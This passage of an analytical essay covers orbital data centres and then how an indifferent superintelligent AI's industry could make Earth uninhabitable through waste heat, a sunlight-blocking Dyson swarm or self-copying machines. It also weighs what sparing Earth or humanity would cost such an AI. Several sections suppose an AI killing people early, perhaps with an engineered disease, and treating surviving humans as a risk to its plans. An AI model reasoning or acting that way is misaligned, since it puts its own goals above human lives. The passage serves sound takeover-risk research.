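Companies are now testing, on a tiny scale, whether it is better to do computing off Earth. On 25 November 2026, the US Federal Communications Commission approved SpaceX's plan to launch up to a million data centre satellites (Los Angeles Times, *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites*, 2026). The satellites would be 70 to 75 metres across and orbit about 500 to 1,000 kilometres up (Szondy, *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*, 2026). Amazon's satellite business, Viasat and the American Astronomical Society had asked the commission to reject the plan. The objections included the risk of collisions and of satellites failing to dispose of themselves safely.

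The computers that companies have actually put in orbit are far smaller. In October 2026, Google launched its first test satellite for computing in space, with four AI chips that together are about as powerful as one server. Scripps News' *Could AI data centers run in space?* reports that the chips can run for about 15 minutes before they must shut down to cool. The startup Starcloud launched a single Nvidia chip in November 2025 and trained a small AI model on it.

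Orbit is attractive for its sunlight. Forethought calculates that a solar panel in a suitable orbit produces three to five times as much energy as the same panel at a good site on the ground. Putting data centres in orbit also avoids local opposition. *As Electorate Rejects Terrestrial Data Centers, Satellite Industry Considers Space Compute* (Saxena, 2026) reports that voters in ten US states backed restrictions on data centres on 3 November 2026.

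Cooling is harder, because a satellite has no air or water to carry heat away. Ariel Ekblaw, co-founder of the company Rendezvous Robotics, compares the servers to "little volcanoes" in Axios' *How data centers in space could become a reality* (2026). Saxena puts the cooling panels needed at 13,000 square feet (about 1,200 square metres) per megawatt of computing. Forethought's calculations imply a similar area, but it thinks light carbon-fibre panels could keep cooling to 2 to 5 percent of the total cost. Nobody has yet flown panels like these on the scale a data centre would need.

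The cost of launching is a bigger obstacle. Forethought estimates that launch costs would have to fall from about $1,500 per kilogram to about $100 before orbital data centres could match the cost of those on the ground. Google estimates that around $200 per kilogram could make them feasible by about 2035, according to Free Press Journal's *AI Data Centres In Space?*. The consultancy BCG estimates that orbital data centres currently cost 2.5 to 3 times as much as those on the ground, and doubts that they will become competitive. Launches are also unreliable. In November 2026 a Vulcan rocket failed and destroyed 40 of Amazon's satellites.

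Hardware failures add to the expense. Forethought assumes that 9 percent of the computing hardware fails each year, as in data centres on the ground. With nobody in orbit to replace it, 38 percent would be dead after five years. A commenter on *Will we really put data centers in space?*, an online discussion of Forethought's analysis, thinks this assumption favours orbit, since hardware might fail more often there. The commenter also objects that Forethought writes off computers on the ground as quickly as those in space, though computers on the ground might stay useful for longer.

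Forethought doesn't expect a meaningful share of the world's computing to be in orbit before 2030, but thinks much of what companies build during the 2030s could go there. It assumes that AI doesn't transform the economy first. A superintelligence might make launches much cheaper or build its computers from material already in space. If it had the power to ignore permit requirements and local voters, it would also have less reason than SpaceX to leave Earth to avoid them.

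For now, these plans suggest that there is more to gain from building computing capacity on the ground first. In Forethought's fastest scenario, orbital data centres would use up to 100 gigawatts by the end of 2030, less than a millionth of the power in the sunlight that reaches Earth. Forethought estimates that computing in space could eventually grow to about a billion times the limit on Earth.

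## How Earth could become uninhabitable while still whole

An AI's industry could end most life on Earth's surface within decades, long before anything took the planet apart. It could overheat the surface, block sunlight, or use living things as fuel and raw material.

### Waste heat

Earth reflects about 30 percent of the 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight it intercepts. It absorbs the other 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts and has to radiate the same amount to keep a steady temperature. If industry adds waste heat, from nuclear reactors or from power beamed down from space, the surface warms until Earth radiates as much as it absorbs from sunlight plus the waste heat.

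Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, worked out how much it warms. The power a surface radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature, so the warming is

ΔT = T₀ × [(1 + Q/S)^(1/4) − 1],

where T₀ is today's average temperature of 288 K, Q is the waste heat and S is the sunlight that Earth absorbs. Waste heat equal to 1 percent of absorbed sunlight gives 0.7 K of warming. If the waste heat equals all the absorbed sunlight, the warming is about 54 K.

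Humanity now uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts, and the waste heat warms the planet by roughly a hundredth of a degree. The greenhouse gases added by people trap more than 60 times as much heat. But waste heat grows with energy use, and it would not take many doublings to become dangerous.

| Waste heat, as a share of absorbed sunlight | Warming | Doublings from today's energy use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 0.7 K | 6 |
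| 9 percent | 6 K | 9 |
| 18 percent | 12 K | 10 |
| 72 percent | 42 K | 12 |
| 100 percent | 54 K | 13 |

Balbi and Lingam chose 6 K of warming as their first danger point because simulations suggest that, if rapid, it could set off chains of extinctions and collapse the world's biodiversity. At about 12 K, heat stress could make large regions unlivable for people and most other mammals. At about 42 K, so much water vapour may reach the upper atmosphere that the planet starts losing its oceans to space. That loss would be slow, but few plants or animals could survive the average temperature, which would already be 57 °C.

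These figures leave out feedbacks, such as the extra water vapour that warmer air holds. Balbi and Lingam compared their formula with climate simulations of the heat from industrial regions. The formula gave 0.36 K of warming, while the simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54 K. The danger points would therefore probably come a little sooner than in the table. The oceans would delay the warming, but only briefly near the surface. With waste heat equal to absorbed sunlight, the top 100 metres of water would at first warm by about a degree every two or three weeks. The deep ocean would take decades to warm.

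Solar power on the ground adds much less heat, because the ground would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway. In Balbi and Lingam's model, a perfectly black panel adds only 0.3 watts of heat for every watt of light it captures. Even if such panels captured all the sunlight Earth intercepts, they would warm the planet by about 27 K.

But an industry that relied on ground solar would run out of land before it reached the waste-heat limit. Covering every continent with panels that are 20 percent efficient would supply about 5 × 10¹⁵ watts, only eight doublings above today's energy use. Nothing could grow under the panels, so a solar-powered AI would be more likely to destroy life on land by shading it than by heating it. The waste-heat limit matters mainly if the AI uses nuclear power or brings energy from space. Fossil fuels couldn't supply that much power for long, since all the world's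 coal would last only a year or two at 10¹⁶ watts. The carbon dioxide from burning it would also do damage.

### How fast industry could grow

Energy use would have to double nine times, about a 500-fold increase, to reach the 6 K point. At 2 percent growth a year, roughly the average since 1800, that would take more than 300 years, but an automated economy might get there in less than twenty years.

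Binder (2026) points out in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that factories can't make workers. Extra machines are of little use without people free to run them, so people consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. An AI that could do all human cognitive work could also control robots, so factories could build their own workforce. A robot that cost $30,000 and replaced $30-an-hour labour around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks.

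Binder used US government data on what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017 to estimate how fast such an economy could grow. He applied von Neumann's method for finding the fastest rate at which industries that supply each other can expand, and found that the economy could double about once a year with no new technology. The doubling time is still well under two years after allowing for the time it takes to build things, and giving up fossil fuels brings it closer to two.

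The start would be slower, because today's economy has few robots and few of the machine tools that make them. Binder estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double, and two more to double again. If total energy use followed the same path and then doubled every year, it would reach the 6 K point about 13 years after the build-out began. If it instead doubled every two years after the slow start, it would take about 20 years.

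Grilo (2026) objects in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* that Binder shows such growth is possible but says very little about how likely it is. This criticism is fair for a forecast about human societies, which might regulate robots or prefer to consume more. An economy that reinvested only half its output would double every 20 months. An indifferent AI in sole control would not spend output on feeding or entertaining people, so it could keep growth much closer to the maximum.

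A sceptic in Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate about AI and growth, points out that earlier transformative technologies didn't bring explosive growth. Binder's reply would be that none of them could manufacture workers. He also considers whether a few tasks might be hard to automate. If people still had to do one task in twenty, output could grow 20-fold before more people were needed, and he expects AI to master the remaining tasks by then. Twenty-fold growth is a little over four doublings, less than halfway to the 6 K point, so his estimate depends on that expectation. It seems a safe one for a superintelligence, since it is best at planning and engineering.

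Energy may impose a tighter limit. Forethought's 2025 essay on the subject argued that growth would speed up, with the number of robots doubling one to five times before its growth rate doubled. In *The industrial explosion*, an online discussion of the essay, a reader replied that the essay underestimates the shortest possible doubling time for solar-powered factories. A panel adds no net energy until it has generated as much as was used to make it. If that takes a year, solar power can't double faster than about every eight months, even if all of it goes into making more panels. Better panels would shorten this minimum doubling time.

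The economist Robin Hanson gets a much faster rate in *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*. He extrapolates from the few earlier times when growth sped up, such as the change from animal brains to human economies, and concludes that the economy would double every month, so nine doublings would take nine months. But a pattern with so few cases is weak evidence, and he doesn't derive the rate from what factories can do. Binder's estimate is more useful because it starts from records of steel, electricity and machinery, although he expects new technology to make it out of date within a few doublings.

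### Whether an AI would limit the heat for its own sake

Machines need cooling too, so an AI would have some reason to stop Earth from getting too hot. In the heat, chips fail more often and erasing a bit takes more energy. Power stations also become less efficient. One that takes in heat at 600 K can turn at most 52 percent of it into work when its surroundings are at 288 K, but only 43 percent when they are at 340 K.

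These losses are modest. An AI that let Earth reach 340 K (67 °C) could use about eleven times as much power as one that stopped at 6 K of warming. It might well limit the warming, but machinery can tolerate conditions that would kill every forest and every person outdoors.

The AI would have a better reason to stop early if it could build somewhere else more suitable. Once a Dyson swarm is working, the extra power the AI could get by letting Earth overheat is less than a billionth of what the swarm collects. Before then, that extra power could be most of what the AI has. The incentive to overheat Earth is therefore strongest in the first decades, when the AI's industry is still mainly on the planet.

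Several AIs sharing Earth would find it harder to stop. Each would get all the output of its own factories but bear only part of the harm from the warming. *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Forethought's interview with Binder, discusses how competition similarly makes it hard for anyone to stick to slow growth. The AIs could agree on a limit, but they would probably set it to suit their machines.

### Lost sunlight

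A Dyson swarm at Mercury's distance from the Sun would block sunlight headed for Earth. Unless the AI left a gap, Earth would lose about the same share of its sunlight as the swarm blocked of the Sun's total light.

Most of the dimming would come near the end of construction. In the simplified version of Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, the swarm doubles in size about every eight months. It would block less than 1 percent of Earth's sunlight five years before completion, about 14 percent two years before, and 37 percent one year before. The sky could therefore look normal to people for most of the construction.

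Plants would lose their light whatever happened to the temperature, and photosynthesis feeds nearly everything that lives on the surface. If none of the captured energy reached Earth, losing 14 percent of the sunlight would cool the planet by about 11 K, and spreading ice would reflect more light and cool it further. The last ice age was only about 6 K colder than today.

But the swarm would also give off heat. If the AI used all the Sun's energy inside Earth's orbit and radiated the waste heat evenly in every direction, Earth would receive as much power as it does now, but as infrared radiation. A planet that absorbed all of it would average about 5 °C, ten degrees colder than today. If a third of the energy went somewhere beyond Earth's orbit, the average would be about −20 °C. In both cases the sky would be dark, and crops such as wheat couldn't grow because infrared can't power photosynthesis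 in plants.

*Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (2023) gives some reason to expect the swarm's heat to come from close to the Sun. It finds that adding mass beyond a small sphere brings extremely little benefit, which favours compact, fairly hot swarms. It also finds that computers working at Landauer's limit gain nothing from nested shells that reuse each other's heat, the design Bradbury proposed. An AI with different engines might still build large, cold shells, and Earth would then get less heat.

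In the coldest case, the AI would point its radiators away from Earth, leaving the planet with only the heat from its own interior. That would keep the surface at around 35 K, cold enough to freeze the air. The sunlit layer of the ocean would cool to freezing point in about a year. Ice would then insulate the water below, so the ocean might take tens of thousands of years to freeze to the bottom.

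Building the swarm outside Earth's orbit would overheat the planet instead. Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable* reports calculations by a researcher named Peters for spheres made of solar panels. A complete sphere large enough to keep its panels efficient would surround both Earth and the Sun and send some of its heat back inwards, warming Earth by 140 K.

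Peters suggests a compromise, a partial swarm at 2.13 times Earth's distance from the Sun. According to pv magazine, it would cover 22 percent of the sphere, capture 4 percent of the Sun's energy and warm Earth by less than 3 K. It would need 1.3 × 10²³ kilograms of silicon, about two-fifths of Mercury's mass. An indifferent AI would have no reason to stop at 4 percent when it could capture nearly all of the Sun's energy.

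An AI could also darken the planet from inside the atmosphere. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) considers solar-powered machines about half a micrometre across that copy themselves using only the gases in the air. Within about two days, one such machine could multiply into enough copies to block all sunlight, not counting the time they would need to spread around the world. They would use only 0.2 percent of the carbon in the atmosphere. Nobody has built such a machine, and Freitas says it would be very difficult, partly because most designs need elements that are scarce in air.

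### Living matter as fuel and raw material

Most of Freitas's paper is about a scenario often called "grey goo", in which microscopic machines eat living things and turn them into more machines. Living matter would suit them because it contains carbon and energy. Rock has little of either in a form they could use.

Freitas estimates that the smallest machine able to consume the biosphere by copying itself would have about 70 million atoms and would need at least 100 seconds to make each copy. If nothing else slowed them down, its descendants could consume the biosphere in about two hours. Machines released in one place and carried by the wind would take about a month to spread, but releasing them at a million sites would cut this to 40 minutes. Scarce elements might slow the copying, and the worst case, sulphur, could make each generation take up to 41 times as long.

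Heat is a more serious limit. Freitas assumes that the machines use about 100 million joules to make each kilogram of new machinery, and that all of this energy becomes waste heat. If they worked slowly enough to warm Earth by only 4 °C, they would need about 20 months to finish. He finds this reassuring, because people could detect faster machines by their heat and would have time to fight slower ones.

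An AI that had already defeated humanity wouldn't need to hide. On the same assumptions, machines that let the surface heat almost to the boiling point of water could finish in about three weeks.

Even those three weeks may be too long, because the machines wouldn't have to convert everything they killed. In an email headed *New paper on Grey Goo problem*, McCluskey (2000) suggested that they could turn 10 percent of the living matter they reached into copies of themselves and store the rest. They would then spread about ten times as fast while giving off the same heat. He argued that the limit is the energy needed to kill living things, which might be far less than the energy needed to rebuild them as machines. This objection is strong because a forest cut into small pieces is dead even if the machines never use its carbon.

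Hal Finney, a programmer, objected that in the contest Freitas imagined, the defending machines are advanced enough to check every cell on the planet, while the attackers are less efficient than green plants. Yudkowsky (2000), replying in *Freitas on Gray Goo*, agreed. Freitas's own figures support the point about efficiency. Plants and other organisms that fix carbon use about 38 million joules per kilogram of carbon, well under half of what he assumes for the attacking machines.

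The most obvious reason for an AI to use living matter would be to get energy. Freitas estimates that living things on land contain about 10⁸ joules per square metre, roughly ten times the energy of the visible sunlight that falls on the same area in a clear eight-hour day. His comparison is about right for a typical patch of land, though the ratio is closer to seven if we include infrared light and average over cloudy days and the seasons.

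For the whole planet, the energy is much less impressive, because oceans cover about 70 percent of the surface and contain very little of the living matter. Freitas estimates that burning the entire biosphere would release about 10²³ joules, but he multiplies a mass that includes water by the energy content of dry wood. Using the carbon mass instead, at wood's 38 million joules per kilogram of carbon, lowers his total to about 4 × 10²² joules. More recent inventories find about half as much carbon in living things as he assumed, which lowers the total further to about 2 × 10²² joules, or between one and two days of the sunlight that Earth intercepts.

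Whether this energy is worth collecting depends on how much the AI already has. It equals more than 30 years of humanity's present energy use, which could matter to an AI that had just taken over the world's power stations. An AI with a complete Dyson swarm would collect that much from the Sun in less than a ten-thousandth of a second.

Even at the start, an AI would get more energy from covering land with solar panels than from burning what grows there. In two weeks, a panel that is 20 percent efficient could produce as much electricity as a power station could get from burning the living matter the panel replaced. An AI clearing land for panels might burn the trees for extra energy, or just push them aside.

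Carbon is a weaker reason. Freitas estimates that coal contains about ten times as much carbon as living things, and carbonate rock thousands of times as much. Living matter is convenient for a machine that needs fuel and building material in one place, but an AI with mines and reactors could get them separately.

### Whether wild nature could outlast people

An AI that saw people as a threat might kill them early, perhaps with an engineered disease, and do little immediate harm to other life. Forests would grow back over farmland and fish stocks would recover. This recovery could last until the AI's industry covered the land or heated it too much, which might take ten to twenty years on Binder's figures. If the AI moved its industry into space early, wild nature might survive until the last few years of the Dyson swarm's construction.

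Light use wouldn't destroy the biosphere. Freitas estimates that living things could replace losses of about 0.4 percent of their total mass a year, and perhaps as much as 10 percent. An AI that wanted only a little timber could take it indefinitely. But one that keeps expanding on Earth will exceed any fixed rate of regrowth after its consumption doubles a few more times.

People in a sealed shelter might outlast the forests, because nobody could light and cool a rainforest without controlling the climate of a large region. But they would have to build the shelter in time, and the AI would have to leave it alone.

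Microbes have the best chance of surviving. Bacteria live in rock as far as 3 kilometres down, and some get their energy from hydrogen that forms underground, so they don't depend on sunlight or surface life. Heat from the surface would take thousands of years to reach the deepest of them. Even if an AI burned every tree, shaded the oceans and boiled the lakes, the bacteria would survive until something dug up the rock they live in.

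## What it would cost an AI to spare Earth

An AI could avoid most of this damage by building its industry in space, keeping its waste heat away from Earth and leaving a gap in its Dyson swarm so that sunlight reaches the planet. Some people expect Earth to be safe even without these measures, because the solar system is so large.

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber gave the usual premise in a speech that TelecomTV's *Moonshot* describes. He said AIs would realise that most resources are "out there in space" and not in Earth's thin biosphere, since Earth gets less than a billionth of the Sun's light. He added that the rest of the light would not go to waste forever. But an AI that set out to collect the rest would also have to decide whether to take the small share that reaches Earth.

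### What the billionaire analogy proves

Yudkowsky replied to this argument in the essay that MIRI republished on 23 September 2024. He was answering effective accelerationists, who want AI development to go as fast as possible. Earth intercepts about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light, which is the area of Earth's disc divided by the area of a sphere with the radius of Earth's orbit. Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, had about $170 billion, and the same fraction of that is $77.18. Yudkowsky argues that Arnault won't send you $77 just because he would hardly miss it.

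Giving at random wouldn't help either. If Arnault spent his whole fortune $77 at a time, he could pay for about 2.2 billion things, but there are far more possible things than that.

The reply shows that the solar system's size alone doesn't protect Earth. In the inequality V − C > W + P, a large solar system makes V a tiny share of what the AI already has, but it doesn't make V smaller than C. For an indifferent AI with nothing to gain from anyone else, W and P are zero, so leaving the gap open gives it slightly less of what it wants and nothing in return.

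The reply doesn't prove that an AI would have no motive to leave the gap. Arnault could easily spend $77 if he wanted to, and Yudkowsky says that nearly everything depends on the "if he wanted to." Arnault also gives to charity, and letting people keep sunlight they already have may be easier than making them a gift. But both points are about motive, so neither supports the argument that an AI would spare Earth because Earth needs such a small share of the sunlight.

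In the version on MIRI's site, Yudkowsky adds that anyone who could make an AI want to keep people alive wouldn't need a large solar system. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so everyone alive needs roughly 800 billion watts in total, less than a hundred-thousandth of the sunlight that falls on Earth. That is true, but the solar system's size still matters to anyone hoping a weak motive would be enough, because an AI needs less motive to spare people if doing so takes a smaller share of its resources.

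### The size of the gap

The $77 is the price of the light that lands on Earth. The hole in the swarm has to be bigger than that suggests, because the Sun is not a point. Every place on Earth's day side gets light from the whole face of the Sun, so the light on its way here forms a tapering beam, as wide as the Sun at one end and as wide as Earth at the other. At a distance a from the Sun, the beam's radius is

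r = R☉(1 − a/d) + R⊕(a/d),

where R☉ is the Sun's radius (696,000 kilometres), R⊕ is Earth's (6,400 kilometres) and d is the distance between them (150 million kilometres). At Mercury's distance, r is about 429,000 kilometres. A hole that wide takes up (r/2a)² of the sphere, or 1.4 × 10⁻⁵, about 30,000 times Yudkowsky's fraction. These figures, like the others here for holes and bands, come from simple geometry and not from a published swarm design.

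If the AI instead cut a hole covering only 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the area of a shell at Mercury's distance from the Sun, people on Earth would see only a tiny part of the Sun through it. Earth would get about 1/30,000 of its normal sunlight, roughly as much as 13 full moons would give.

The hole also has to follow Earth around the Sun once a year, while collectors at Mercury's distance orbit every 88 days. Each collector would therefore have to turn edge-on to the sunlight whenever it passed between Earth and the Sun. A collector orbiting in the same plane as Earth would have to do this for less than seven hours every 116 days.

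A cruder method is to leave a fixed band open all the way around the swarm, in the plane of Earth's orbit. The band covers r/a of the sphere, about 0.74 percent, or more than 500 times the area of the moving hole. The AI couldn't clear it just by choosing orbits, because every orbit around the Sun crosses that plane twice. Collectors would have to turn edge-on at each crossing, or hover on the pressure of sunlight instead of orbiting. Hovering works only for material lighter than about 1.5 grams per square metre, a fifth of the weight of the iron film that Armstrong and Sandberg thought most likely.

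Treating the Sun as a point gives a band of only 0.004 percent. That is right for a swarm at Earth's distance from the Sun, but at Mercury's distance a band that narrow would leave Earth with less than 1 percent of its sunlight.

| Swarm's distance from the Sun (Earth = 1) | Moving hole | Fixed band |
|---|---|---|
| 0.39 (Mercury) | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.74 percent |
| 0.72 (Venus) | 8 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.18 percent |
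| 0.99 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.009 percent |
| 1 | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.004 percent |

Scaled to Arnault's fortune, the moving hole at Mercury's distance would cost $2.3 million and the fixed band about $1.3 billion. But the AI could recover nearly all of this loss, because almost all the light that passes through either opening misses Earth. By the time light from the moving hole reaches Earth's distance, it has spread over a patch 2.2 million kilometres in radius, nearly six times the distance to the Moon. Collectors just beyond Earth could cover that patch and catch the light that missed Earth, adding about 0.04 percent to the swarm's total area. Catching the light from the fixed band would take a complete ring of collectors, which would add about 10 percent.

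With the outer collectors in place, the fraction of sunlight lost falls back towards 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, so Yudkowsky's figure is a reasonable estimate of the loss if the AI is willing to do some extra engineering. The AI would also have to keep the gap clear, because collectors that fail or drift would gradually block it.

### Heat and matter

Leaving a gap in the swarm for sunlight wouldn't spare Earth if the swarm's heat made the planet too hot. Earth would receive infrared from the swarm in addition to its normal sunlight, and the infrared could carry as much power as the sunlight if the swarm radiated evenly in every direction. If Earth absorbed all of that infrared, its average surface temperature would be about 86 °C, according to Balbi and Lingam's formula.

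*The photovoltaic Dyson sphere* (Peters, 2025) concludes that only a structure reaching beyond Earth's orbit could let life continue here while keeping solar panels cool enough to work well. Even then, people would need some way to control the planet's temperature. According to Universe Today, Peters found that smaller spheres inside Earth's orbit either got too hot for their own panels or took too much of Earth's light. An AI that settled for Peters's partial swarm would give up 96 percent of the Sun's power. The same share of Arnault's fortune would be $163 billion.

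An AI could probably send much less waste heat toward Earth by pointing its radiators away from the planet. It could also put up a screen that lets sunlight through and blocks infrared. At 50,000 kilometres from Earth, the screen would have to be about four times as wide as the planet and would need constant steering to stay in place, but it would still be a small project compared with a Dyson swarm.

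Leaving Earth intact also means giving up its matter, which could be a far greater loss than the sunlight. For an AI with slow reversible computers, the planet could add about 1.8 percent to its computing. The same share of Arnault's fortune is about $3 billion, or 40 million times the equivalent figure for sunlight. If the AI could extract the Sun's heavy elements, Earth would add only roughly 0.01 percent, equivalent to about $20 million.

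An AI that mined the Sun might not stop at the heavy elements. The post *on eating the sun* notes that the Sun holds the vast majority of the mass within four light-years of Earth. If the AI took the whole Sun apart, it would have to light Earth some other way. Fusion-powered lamps that matched today's sunlight for 5 billion years would use about 4 × 10¹⁹ kilograms of hydrogen, or 2 × 10⁻¹¹ of the Sun's mass, if they wasted no energy. The AI would give up less mass this way than by leaving the Sun alone, but it would also have to keep enough mass at the center of the solar system to hold Earth in its orbit, or else move the planet.

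### What a year's delay costs

These figures are shares of the solar system, and they become negligible for an AI that expects to spread much further. Ord (2021) estimates in *The Edges of Our Universe* that about 20 billion galaxies are still within reach, with between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. An AI that could reach them all would give up about 10⁻²¹ or less of what it could get if it spared the Sun and all its planets. The same share of Arnault's fortune is less than a billionth of a dollar.

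The AI would lose far more through delay. As the universe expands, distant galaxies move permanently out of reach. A probe leaving now at the speed of light could reach galaxies now up to 16.5 billion light-years away, and this limit shrinks by about one light-year every year. Because volume depends on the cube of the radius, the reachable volume shrinks by about three parts in 16.5 billion each year. Ord rounds this to one part in 5 billion, or about three galaxies a year.

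| Delay | Share of the reachable universe lost |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.000000002 percent |
| 1 year | 0.00000002 percent |
| 1 million years | About 0.02 percent |
| 100 million years | About 2 percent |
| 1 billion years | About 20 percent |

The proportions are almost the same for any probe that travels at between 2 and 100 percent of the speed of light. Slower probes can reach far fewer galaxies, but they lose about the same share of them each year. This assumes the standard model of cosmology, in which the universe's expansion keeps accelerating. Ord says this assumption isn't settled, and that his limits might not apply if it is wrong.

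By coincidence, an AI that never leaves the solar system would lose about the same fraction from a one-year delay. The Sun will shine for roughly another 5 billion years, so finishing a Dyson swarm one year late would waste about one part in 5 billion of its remaining light.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimates in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) that keeping people alive would probably slow an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. For Arnault, the equivalent loss would be about $3 for a month's delay and $34 for a year's. In the comments, Greenblatt describes an AI that builds at full speed until it has enough industry to make shelters, moves people into them, and then carries on building. It pauses only if the work would otherwise kill people who are still outside.

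Moving 8.3 billion people in a month would mean moving about 3,200 every second. But the move would delay the AI only while it had to pause building, so if it could keep building in space as it moved people, the move could take much longer without adding much delay.

Sparing the planet would delay the AI more than sheltering its people would, because the AI would have to do more of its early growth in space. One commenter suspects this matters a great deal, since starting from the Moon and Mercury involves delays that are harder to avoid. Greenblatt estimates the delay at less than three years, and probably less than one.

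Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for Mercury allows a rough check on Greenblatt's estimate. In the simplified version of their calculation, starting with one square kilometre of solar panels instead of 1,000 adds seven years. If sparing Earth meant that the AI could send only a thousandth as much equipment to Mercury at the start, it would lose about 1.4 billionths of the reachable universe. That is more than twice the loss from a three-year delay, so the estimate may be too low, but the loss would still be tiny.

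Sparing Earth would take only a tiny share of the AI's resources, but another commenter objects that even a billionth of the reachable galaxies is an enormous amount of material. By Ord's lower count of stars, a one-year delay would lose the AI more than 20 stars for every person alive. The commenter compares the AI to someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents. Such a person would buy only peaches, rather than spend 1 percent of the fruit budget on apples.

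A third commenter makes a similar point about matter. Suppose keeping one person in modest comfort takes 8 tonnes of material. If that material could instead perform 10³⁵ operations per second per kilogram, then for each second of the person's life the AI would give up as much computing as all of today's computers could do in about 3 billion years. Yet 8 tonnes for each of 8.3 billion people is only about a hundred-billionth of Earth's mass.

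Greenblatt answers that he uses "caring slightly" to mean being willing to give up a small fraction of one's resources, however large the total. Whether an AI would care in that way depends on its goals. Sparing Earth would take the same amount of resources either way, but an AI that measures the loss in stars, rather than as a fraction of what it has, has a much stronger reason not to spare Earth.

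### Earth, shelters and uploads

Greenblatt expects that preserving Earth would use more of an AI's resources than keeping people physically alive, and that keeping them only as uploads would use the least. He thinks preserving Earth would probably take less than a billionth of the AI's resources, and that uploads might take about a trillionth.

| What the AI keeps | Power needed (watts) | Share of the Sun's output | Delay, by Greenblatt's estimates |
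|---|---|---|---|
| Earth, lit and habitable | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Under 3 years, probably under 1 |
| Everyone, in shelters | 8 × 10¹³ | 2 × 10⁻¹³ | Under 1 year, probably under 1 month |
| Everyone, as running uploads | 1.7 × 10¹¹ | 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ | Similar to shelters |

Yudkowsky's figure of 800 billion watts covers only the energy that people's bodies use. The power figure for shelters is 100 times as large because it assumes that crops grown under lamps turn 1 percent of the electricity into food. The figure for uploads assumes 20 watts each, about what a living brain uses.

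Sheltering everyone would take about 1/2,000 of the power needed to light the whole planet, and running everyone as uploads would take about 1/500 of the power needed for shelters. But a patient AI would lose more from delay than from giving up that power, and the options differ much less in delay. At Ord's rate, a five-year delay loses a billionth of the reachable universe, and a delay of less than two days loses a trillionth. Two days is little time to find and scan 8.3 billion people. Greenblatt says in the comments that the delays for shelters and uploads seem comparable, so his figure of a trillionth is plausible only if the AI can do the scanning without delaying much else.

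Leaving people alive could also be risky for the AI, and this risk might matter more to it than any of the delays. Ord points out that a year's delay is worthwhile if it improves the chance of success by one part in 5 billion. By the same reasoning, if leaving people free on Earth created a one-in-a-million chance that they would someday ruin the AI's plans, perhaps by building a rival AI, it should be willing to wait up to 5,000 years to avoid that risk.

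This adds to the burden of sparing the whole Earth relative to the other options, because an AI can watch people in shelters more easily than people with a planet to themselves, and it can switch uploads off. Greenblatt also doubts that a very small motive to spare people would do much to prevent deaths if killing people helped the AI take power.

Sparing Earth would take some of an AI's attention, even if it took very few resources. Greenblatt notes that people and organisations are almost never good at pursuing tiny aims unrelated to the rest of their work. He thinks an AI in the middle of a huge industrial expansion might do better, but he considers it unlikely but possible that an AI would care slightly about people and never get around to saving them.

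### Impatience and races

So far, this section has considered an AI that is in no hurry. An AI that cares less about the future than the present, or that has a rival, loses far more from the same delay.

| Situation | Cost of a month's delay | Cost of a year's delay |
|---|---|---|
| Patient AI with no rivals | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| AI that discounts the future at 1 percent a year | 0.08 percent | 1 percent |
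| AI that discounts the future at 21 percent a year | 2 percent | 21 percent |
| Patient AI racing an equal rival | 3 percent | 33 percent |

The middle rows assume that everything the AI values has to wait for the expansion. The 21 percent is the discount rate of the AI that wanted to keep a tungsten cube on a desk. That AI loses about a billion times as much from a month's delay as a patient AI does.

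An AI with only a very small motive to spare people might not accept a delay to do so, even if it were far more patient than any human. Greenblatt says such a motive may not be enough if a month's delay would lose the AI much more than a millionth of the value it could otherwise get. At a discount rate of 0.0012 percent a year, a month's delay loses about a millionth. An AI with that rate would value something 58,000 years away half as much as the same thing today.

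Earth also makes up a larger share of what an impatient AI stands to gain. The gap in the swarm makes no difference to the AI until the swarm is nearly complete, and distant galaxies take billions of years to reach. In the first few years, almost all of the AI's industry may be on Earth, so if it cares mainly about those years, keeping the planet habitable could mean giving up most of what it wants. Greenblatt thinks most kinds of impatience would at least make a takeover less likely, since such an AI has less to gain from one and more reason to accept a deal with people.

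The last row of the table covers two equal AIs whose industries double every year, and which will eventually divide the reachable universe in proportion to their size. If one of them pauses for a month, it is about 6 percent smaller than its rival from then on and ends up with 48.6 percent of the universe instead of 50. If it pauses for a year, it ends up with a third. If the larger AI can defeat the smaller one, the AI that paused could lose everything, even if the pause was short.

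The two AIs could avoid almost all of this loss by agreeing to pause together. If both stop for the same month, neither falls behind, and each loses only the 2 × 10⁻¹¹ it would lose without a rival. But each would need a way to check that the other had stopped.

AIs racing each other would find it harder to spare the whole Earth than to keep people in a shelter or store them as uploads. One AI could do either of those by itself, as long as the others didn't interfere. Keeping Earth lit and cool would take the cooperation of every AI with a large industry near the Sun, because any one of them could block its sunlight or overheat its surface.

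## Whether an AI would have its own reasons to keep Earth or its people

Keeping people alive would take so small a share of a superintelligence's resources that a very weak motive might be enough. In a 2023 online exchange with Soares, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that an AI could easily have such a motive, even if its makers had failed to give it the goals they intended.

### A trillionth of kindness

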